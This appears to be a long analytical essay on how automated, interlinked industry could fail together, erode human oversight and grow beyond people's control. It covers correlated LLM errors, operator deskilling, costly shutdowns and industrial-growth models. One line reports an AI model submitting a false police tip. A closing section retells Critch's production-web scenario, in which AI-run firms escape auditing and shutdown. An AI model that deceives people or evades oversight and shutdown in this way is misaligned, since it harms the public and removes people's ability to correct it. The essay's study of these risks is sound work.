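A company can avoid some shared software by choosing a different supplier, but this works less well with AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Firms that each buy the best model they can find may therefore end up with models that have similar faults.

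Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that people choose them independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on the baseline, for instance on whether it accounts for question difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) illustrates the problem with its finding that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising outcome pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the models reason quite differently.

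Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer. They measured how different 38 models were by testing how well their responses to open-ended prompts compressed together. On ten benchmarks, models that differed more by this measure shared fewer errors, though the association was modest. Groups of five models picked for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, which is a useful gain but far less than five independent judges would provide.

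Copies of one model add even less. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten agents were as useful as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents could not raise that number above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.5.

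Programs that AI writes also tend to fail together. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program independently, and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of the 146 pairs of programs in different programming languages for which they could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

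### A thousand purchasing agents

Even a small correlation between firms' errors can make their combined error much larger. Suppose 1,000 factories buy steel, and each one's weekly order is typically wrong by 10 tonnes. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 316 tonnes. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the total is typically wrong by about 3,200 tonnes. (The formula is *σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *σ* is the typical error of one order, *n* is the number of factories and *ρ* is the correlation.) In the beer game experiments, one model placed different orders in identical games. Such random variation largely cancels across a thousand firms, but errors from a shared habit, such as failing to count goods already on the way, add up.

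Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interviews. With the language models, about 20 per cent had none. Purchasing agents could neglect a good steelworks in the same way, and it might close before a shortage made it necessary. Kim and colleagues also cite the counterargument that applicants may gain on average when firms agree, because those with several offers have more choice and firms still fill about as many jobs. Suppliers might also do well enough in a calm market, since buyers that the favourite turned away would try the next on the list, but in a shortage those buyers would all try the next supplier on the same day.

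Answering exam questions and hiring people are very different from running a mill. Factories also give their agents different data, instructions and spending limits, which should make their errors less alike. Tieman and Markou leave agents that use tools to future work, so nobody can yet put a figure on *β* for purchasing or control agents in real companies.

### The case for sharing

For most companies, a shared platform may still be the safer choice. AWS had engineers working on its fault around midnight, and afterwards it switched off the faulty automation worldwide before it could fail in another region. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little over an hour. A small gear factory with its own server might have nobody on duty until morning, and even Toyota, with far more money, had a backup that didn't work.

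Whether sharing is worth the risk depends on how much harm it does when every plant stops at once. Suppose private systems fail independently, each on 1 day in 100, and a better-maintained shared system fails on 1 day in 1,000. Over 1,000 days, 1,000 plants would lose 10,000 days of production with private systems and 1,000 with the shared one. But with private systems, about ten plants are down on any given day, and almost never more than 30, so the rest can make up for them. With the shared system, all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. The owner of one plant should prefer the shared system, but a government that has to keep food or water flowing might not. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a similar formal result from 2021, in which Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier,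 independent judgments would.

A day without production does little harm if every plant's customers hold three days' stock. Toyota, AWS and CrowdStrike's customers also had undamaged machines to restart and engineers who could find the fault, which is in large part why these stoppages lasted hours or days rather than months.

Companies also have options between sharing one system and each running their own. InfoQ (2025) reported that after the AWS outage, engineers debated whether to spread their software over several regions or leave the public cloud. Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could keep using those copies during the failure. Using entirely different equipment gives better protection, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because it adds complexity and leads to maintenance mistakes. A mill with two makes of controller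 needs parts and training for both, and a technician who works on the second make only twice a year is more likely to set it up wrongly.

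## How people lose the ability to notice, take over or switch off

People are slow and clumsy at work they rarely do. This problem affects almost everyone who looks after automatic machinery, and a technician who works on one make of controller only twice a year has a mild form of it. Linked industry relies on these people to do such work in an emergency. Over the years they may stop seeing the process directly, find that it moves faster than they can respond, and forget how to run it by hand. Eventually so much may depend on what the process produces that switching it off would itself do serious harm.

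### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human part of the job harder. Engineers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them. But engineers' own mistakes cause many of the problems, and operators are left with the tasks the engineers could not automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

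Taking over requires practice, and more skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong already. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot in both directions. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. If the controller on the hypothetical mill's ore bin fails and its operator adjusts the conveyor by hand, the ore level may swing much as it does under a badly tuned controller, and the operator can't easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

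Knowledge of the process fades too. People build it up by trying things and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that preparation.

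Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer that the company probably installed because it makes decisions faster and better than they do. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

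The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them time on a simulator, though a simulator can't prepare them for faults that nobody has foreseen. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

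The paper is mostly argument, and some of the experiments it cites had less worrying results. In one, pilots using an autopilot planned less thoroughly in abnormal weather and similar conditions, but more thoroughly when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

### Controllers who can't see the road

Staff in Perth monitor Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains from 1,500 kilometres away, according to Business News. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) examined 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In ten of these incidents, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. Without a driver to see that a road is wet, a controller depends on somebody at the mine to report it.

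In the most common type of incident, with 18 cases, a vehicle with a driver got in the way of a driverless truck. Seven of these ended in a collision. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of them, in which a driverless truck turned at an intersection that existed in the control software but was not marked on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck's route.

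Each controller at an automated mine looked after about 25 trucks on average, and research that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite found controllers going up to six hours without a break. A controller may cope when trucks need help one at a time, but if a radio fault stops all 25 at once and each takes ten minutes to deal with, the controller won't reach the last truck for four hours. A company that sets its staffing by the usual rate of separate faults will have too few people when one fault stops many trucks.

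Taking over can itself be dangerous. After a wireless failure, two driverless trucks stopped and two operators went out to drive them away manually. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, but staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not restart. When staff deactivated the last of the other vehicles, both trucks set off. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators had not looked at them.

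### A race against the ore bin

A person can prevent a fault from doing damage only by noticing it, finding its cause and acting in time. Suppose the level sensor on an ore bin sticks at "full". The controller stops the conveyor that fills the bin, and the display looks normal while the mill empties it at 1,000 tonnes an hour. Once the bin is empty, the steel balls that grind the ore start to damage the mill's lining. The times below are invented, except the 15 minutes for diagnosis, which comes from the shorter of Bainbridge's times for getting a feel for a plant.

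| Who responds | Notice | Travel | Diagnose | Act | Total | Ore needed in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator running the conveyor by hand | 1 min | none | 2 min | 1 min | 4 min | 67 tonnes |
| Operator watching screens | 3 min | none | 15 min | 2 min | 20 min | 333 tonnes |
| Technician on call at home | 3 min | 30 min | 15 min | 2 min | 50 min | 833 tonnes |

With 200 tonnes in the bin, only the operator running the conveyor by hand can save the mill. The mill's owner could move from the top row of the table to the bottom over ten years, saving wages at each step, without anybody checking whether the bin was still big enough. Slack and human skill can partly replace each other, so a company that cuts both loses more protection than it would expect from looking at either cut alone.

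Some faults develop too fast for any operator to intervene. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a truck that lost its grip and slid for nine seconds before coming to rest. In the Spanish blackout of April 2025, the grid separated from France only 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation, and even the automatic emergency plans did not prevent the collapse.

Even with plenty of time, people may not notice what a system has done. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Philadelphia police learned only in October that a model made by the AI company Anthropic had entered a false tip on their website in July.

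### How quickly skill fades

Some of the best recent data on lost skill come from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that helps find adenomas, which the doctors then used for some procedures but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the ASCO Post. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of procedures (226 of 795) before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the first months after.

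The drop was six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed that winter. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). That would be a change of habit as much as a loss of skill, and doctors might reverse it quickly.

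The loss of skill could be larger in industry, because the doctors still handled the camera themselves every day, whereas an operator who only watches a plant gets no practice. On the other hand, many plant faults set off an alarm, and a missed adenoma does not. The study also measured routine work, not emergencies.

Pilots are a closer comparison. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds in a control room, operators may lose the ability to work out that a valve needs turning long before they forget which valve to turn.

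### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

On 19 March 2019, attackers locked files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with plants in 40 countries. The company shut down its network and refused to pay a ransom. Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to the office network, but staff could no longer see customer lists or orders. The attack cost the company about $71 million (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

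How well each plant coped depended partly on luck. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computer system printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, and the plant worked almost normally. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes how staff in Hamburg had printed a list of their 16,000 spare parts months earlier, while British staff drew plans with pencil and ruler and faxed them. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for customer data.

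At some plants, engineers had automated certain machines so thoroughly that no current employee had ever run them by hand, a company executive says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Retired workers came back to help. The executive thought the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that restoring some manual controls made sense.

The division that shapes aluminium into parts suffered most. It was at 50 per cent of capacity by the Friday of that week (Adomaitis, 2019) and at about 85 per cent of normal output after five weeks (Process Engineering, *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack*, 2019). The other divisions produced close to normal amounts, but with much more labour. Jaguar Land Rover, by contrast, produced nothing for more than five weeks after it was attacked in 2025.

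Hydro's recovery is good evidence that a large company can still fall back on people and paper. But Hydro also had working power, phones and suppliers, and pensioners who remembered the old methods. In twenty years, the pensioners may have only ever watched screens and never learned those methods.

### When stopping costs more than waiting

Hydro could switch off its network within hours because its factories could keep working without it. But Hydro's spokesman told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to the factories' heavy machinery could endanger workers and cause harmful emissions. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes a process that operators can simply shut down from an aircraft in flight, which they have to keep stable.

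Dependence outside the plant raises the cost further. Suppose a company that supplies food shops suspects that its ordering software has a serious fault. If *q* is the probability that the suspicion is right, *L* the loss from leaving a faulty system on, and *S* the cost of switching it off, then switching off is worthwhile only if

*q* > *S*/*L*

Let *L* be $20 million. While the company still has clerks who can order by phone, switching off costs *S* = $1 million, so managers should do it once they are 5 per cent sure there is a fault. After the clerks have gone, *S* is $10 million, and managers should wait until they are at least 50 per cent sure. Equally careful managers who see the same warning signs will therefore let a real fault run for longer. If *S* exceeds *L*, they should leave even a known fault running until they have a replacement.

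When automated systems supply food, water or electricity, much of the harm from a shutdown falls on the public and may include deaths. Shutting down can therefore become impractical even where nobody disputes who has the political authority to order it. Stockpiles and a practised manual fallback reduce the harm, but a red button in the control room or a law that requires a human supervisor does not.

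### The safety record

Defenders of automation can answer that people cause far more accidents than they prevent. BHP, which runs the Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, claims that its mines with driverless trucks have 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than its mines without them (quoted in AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that Rio Tinto found a tenfold difference in near-misses between its driverless and manual sites.

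Independent researchers found a much smaller difference. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia. Trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11 per cent fewer. Yet Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90 per cent in the overall incident rate at Jimblebar over four years. Both figures could be right if incidents became rarer with both kinds of truck, in which case removing the drivers can't explain the whole improvement. Incident counts also understate one benefit of driverless trucks, since nobody is hurt when two of them collide.

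The evidence that robots reduce injuries is fairly strong for factories but more mixed for warehouses. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2020) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries in the United States by about 16 per cent, and by 28 per cent in manufacturing. Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran found fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses. Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries* gives figures that probably come from that study: 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more of the less severe kind, such as strains. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes the overall effect as a reshuffling of risk. But according to OnLabor, a union coalition found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54 per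 cent more than at its other sites. This raw comparison can't separate the effect of the robots from other differences between the sites, such as the pace of work.

Automation probably reduces the everyday accidents that kill and injure workers, especially in mines and factories, but accident statistics can't show whether it makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose automation saves 10,000 lives a year worldwide. An added yearly risk of 1 in 80,000 of an event that kills 800 million people would, on average, cancel that gain. Even a century of accident records from every mine and factory in the world would be too short to tell whether the added risk is 1 in 8,000 a year or zero.

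## Whether linked industry could run and grow without people

A plant that nobody can run by hand may still depend on people in other ways. At the invented mill, fitters replace the worn lining, and the firms that make its motors and sensors employ workers too. If they all stopped work, the mill would eventually stop. But a group of industries that made all its own machines, robots and spare parts, and did its own repairs, could keep going without them. Whether industry could sustain itself therefore depends more on its closure, meaning how much of what it needs it makes itself, than on how many robots it has.

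### What closure requires

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, divide closure into three requirements. A system has *matter closure* if it can make all its parts from raw materials and assemble them, *energy closure* if it can power all of this work, and *information closure* if it can direct the work. It also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. A gear factory that makes gears for its own machines, but only half as fast as they wear out, will eventually stop.

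Making one missing input often creates a need for others. If the gear factory's owner adds a bearing plant, that plant needs grinding machines and special steel, which may need further plants. Designers have to repeat this process until no required input comes from outside.

Freitas and Merkle repeat an argument that American factories, taken together, already prove that a system can make all its own parts (closure), since other factories made each one. Critics object that those factories are full of people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes its whole structure counts as self-replicating even if humans control it. That definition is fair, but it leaves open whether industry could carry on if the humans left.

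### A factory for the Moon

In 1980, a NASA team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, but nobody has built it. It would start from a 100-ton "seed" that included a seven-ton plant for making computer chips, and it would double in size every year using only sunlight and lunar soil. After ten years, it would be about a thousand times larger.

The team's calculations, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), show why the last part of closure is the hardest. A factory made of the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. A simplified factory made of 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms. But both designs reached more than 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. The team concluded that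 it might be cheaper to send the remaining 5 to 10 per cent from Earth, as "vitamins".

Companies on Earth have a similar reason not to pursue full closure, since buying a difficult part usually costs less than building an industry to make it. The team also thought a lunar factory might work poorly without a few people there to deal with unexpected faults.

But the team warned that ordinary automation could eventually turn a whole country's industry into a self-replicating system that needs little human labour, even if nobody set out to build one. It called this "superautomation" and expected it soon. More than forty years later, no country is close, so newer forecasts also call for caution.

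### Robots that build robots

The NASA team proposed a series of milestones in which a system would copy itself first from ready-made parts, later from processed materials such as metal stock, and finally from raw materials. Today's robot factories haven't fully reached the first milestone.

The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), it can make 10,000 robots a year, at one every ten minutes. At that speed, making 10,000 takes about 1,670 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year. Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026) reports that robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, while Siemens digital systems manage production.

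Figure's *BotQ* describes an American plant designed to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. The company planned to have its robots assemble components and carry goods between stations, under human oversight. It makes hands, motor units and batteries itself but buys many individual parts from other firms. By April 2026 the plant was producing a robot every hour, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026). At that rate it would make 8,760 a year even if it never stopped, which is below its designed capacity.

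Company statements about what their robots do warrant some caution. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive spoke of a "fleet" of its robots at work in a BMW factory. BMW told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a single robot had practised there outside working hours. Humanoids have since entered more car factories, but people still work faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

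Robots have also helped assemble other robots at FANUC's plant in Japan for decades. None of these factories makes its own chips, steel or machine tools, or builds other factories, so claims that automated industry could do these things are projections.

### Calculating growth without workers

The most detailed projections use *input-output tables*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Statisticians compile them by asking businesses what they buy and from which industries, then adding up the answers. The steelmaking column shows how much ore, coal, electricity and repair work goes into each dollar of steel. Other tables list the buildings and machinery each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

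An invented economy with one industry shows how to get from such a table to a growth rate. Its only product serves as material, fuel and machinery, including robots. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of inputs and requires 0.6 units of machinery, and 8 per cent of the machinery wears out every year. With 60 units of machinery, the economy makes 100 units a year. It uses up 50 as inputs and 4.8 to replace worn machinery, and can add the other 45.2 to its original 60. Its growth rate is

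(1 − 0.5)/0.6 − 0.08 ≈ 0.753

or about 75 per cent a year. If new machinery starts work immediately, output doubles in about 11 months. If people consume half of the 50 units left after inputs, growth falls to 0.25/0.6 − 0.08, or about 34 per cent, and output doubles roughly every two years.

Real economies grow far more slowly, largely because new machines need people to run them. If each unit of output required one worker, and the workforce grew by 1 per cent a year, output could grow no faster than 1 per cent a year, however many machines were built. Without this limit, output rises in proportion to machinery. Economists call this an AK model, and FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that investment in such a model never has diminishing returns.

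With several industries, growth also depends on their relative sizes. Suppose the invented economy has a materials industry and a machinery industry, and each uses 0.5 units of materials and 0.6 units of machinery per unit of output. If the two are the same size, they can grow together at 75 per cent. If the economy starts with nine units of materials for every unit of machinery, nearly half the materials have no use until the machinery industry catches up.

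The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which any number of industries can grow together. If *x* lists the output of every industry, and all output goes back into production, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the value of *g* that solves this equation with a positive output for every industry. The solution also gives the best mix of industries. For the one-industry economy, the equation is 1 = 0.5 + 0.048 + 0.6*g*, so *g* is again 0.753.

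### Binder's estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the US government's tables for 402 industries. Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half of what it made.

The calculation assumes AI that can do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to this. Apart from the AI and robots, the calculation uses the production methods of 2017, the most recent year with full tables. Robots affect the result less than one might expect, because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours,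 or about six weeks of continuous work.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series on the subject, adds complications one at a time. These are the doubling times in years:

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as they are today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
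| Also delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Doubling every year therefore describes an economy that reinvests everything. If people consume enough to roughly halve growth, and the other costs are included, doubling takes two to three years. That is still about ten times as fast as rich countries grow today. Binder also writes in the August article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference. The technical tables show a larger effect, with the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants are used as they are today.

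Growth also could not start at full speed, because machinery makes up only 1.1 per cent of American output and would make up 17.1 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift, using energy output as the best guide to the size of the whole economy. If half of output went into investment and new plant took six months to start work, energy output would take 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again.

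The tables are good evidence about the materials and equipment that industry uses, but they contain no evidence about whether or when AI will be able to do the work. A comment posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly says that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, also found that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek show that the results depend heavily on the choice of model, with standard growth models allowing anything from slower growth to output that becomes infinite in finite time.

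### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a longer path in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In its first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, perhaps through phones that watch each task and give advice. They guess that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that the number of manual workers could double as office jobs disappear. Together, these changes would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in output.

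In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and factories build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and they reach this figure in two ways. First, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (their note has billions, which must be a slip). At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its equipment and buildings are worth, and they expect that running factories continuously and managing them better would shorten this. Second, they calculate that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, then lengthen this to allow for the cost of new factories. Elsewhere in the note they give "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time, so the estimate of about a year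 is less certain than it sounds.

This estimate is close to Binder's, but it isn't independent confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and double in number in days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so they show how fast something can multiply when it gets complicated inputs from outside. A closed industry would have to make those inputs itself.

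### The hardest inputs to replace

Chips are the clearest difficulty. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, and put chips at the top of the list of "vitamins". In Binder's model, data centres make up only about 0.5 per cent of output. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chipmaking is so complicated, and its equipment takes so long to deliver, that more money might not speed it up much. Binder doubted this but had not studied it in detail, and accepted that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to mass-produce.

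An input can make up a small share of a product's cost and still be essential, since a robot doesn't work without its chips. If production methods are fixed, then once stocks run out, everything that needs chips can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If that supply grew by 15 per cent a year, so would the rest of the economy, even if every other industry could double its output each year.

Precision machine tools raise a similar problem. Some parts that once took Figure more than a week to cut on computer-controlled machines now take under 20 seconds to form in steel moulds, but somebody has to make the moulds accurately. Freitas and Merkle also list ball bearings and precision instruments among the parts that a self-copying factory might have to import. Binder models the United States as a closed economy, and so assumes that American industry could make whatever tools and components it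 now buys abroad.

Maintenance is harder to judge, because the tables include the cost of replacing worn equipment but not the skill needed to find an unfamiliar fault. In response to worries about jobs that resist automation, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a twentyfold increase in output. This is a good answer about growth, but the industry will still stop without people unless that last task is automated too.

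People who controlled an essential input would therefore keep some power over the system, though perhaps not enough to stop it quickly. If they withheld chips from the one-industry economy, growth would end when the stocks ran out. But with machinery wearing out at 8 per cent a year, more than half of it would remain after eight years. Withholding repairs might stop the machines within days.

Raw materials look more likely to slow growth than to prevent it. Iron is plentiful. In an economy ten times today's size, mining a tonne of copper would take about three times as much equipment as it does now, though aluminium could replace copper in many uses. Dysprosium, a metal used in strong magnets, is harder to supply, because getting enough might mean processing 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths. The remaining oil couldn't support an economy five times today's size with current methods.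 In Binder's model, an economy that ran on solar power and four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5 years, though Binder later agreed with a reader that four hours is not enough.

Permits and land depend on political decisions that the tables don't cover. For later estimates of four to eight months per doubling, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that regulation causes no delay at all. Its method for handling delays also shows how much a wait would matter. If every new plant in the one-industry economy starts work *L* years after industry commits the materials, then

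*g* = 0.833*e*^(−*gL*) − 0.08

Growth falls from 75 per cent a year to 34 per cent with a two-year wait for permits, 21 per cent with a five-year wait and 14 per cent with a ten-year wait. Even at 14 per cent, output doubles about every five years. Slow permits therefore greatly reduce growth but don't stop it, though a refusal to grant land or permits could. Binder thinks some country would always grant them because the profits would be so large, but this is a political forecast, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

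### Speed and harm

Fast growth doesn't have to hurt anyone. In the version of the one-industry economy where people consume half the surplus, the amount they receive also doubles every two years. Binder notes that the same machines could build either drones or hospitals.

Faster growth would give people less time to notice a problem and respond, but closure matters more for whether they can respond at all. If an industry doubles every year but relies on 10,000 technicians, they can stop it by refusing to work, whereas no strike could stop an industry that grows by only 2 per cent a year but needs no workers.

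## How production could drift away from human needs

An industry that needs no workers could still produce food, houses and hospitals for people. The best-known argument that it might not is the production web story in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, humanity dies out even though nobody sets out to harm people.

### The production web

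The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing firms turn it into management software. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

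The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join factories whose robots can build almost anything, and the group can then produce far more of its own inputs than any real industry does. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

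At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Oversight fails for mundane reasons. Because banks run by people are too slow for the companies, they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Competition law offers little help because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers, who are getting more for less. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

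By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are widespread and well defended, and people can't stop them without losing their own basic supplies. The companies no longer need anyone's goodwill, so less and less of what they make reaches people. Production eventually uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and oxygen. Oxygen is the least plausible of these, since burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use up less than 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

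### Different steps, same outcome

Critch tells the story several times, rearranging the steps. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or fall behind. Some people ask officials to shut down the web of companies, which would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

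Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is an example. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. Critch adds that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away.

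In the production web, competition keeps the process going even if one company opts out. If the hypothetical steelworks refused to let software run its purchasing, a cheaper rival could take its customers, and software would still end up making most of the industry's purchases. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI may therefore achieve little, because another company takes its place. Critch thinks safety work on individual systems is still necessary, but also wants governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure. Some processes that persist when their participants change are beneficial. For example, the safety habits of a high-reliability organisation can outlast any particular member of staff.

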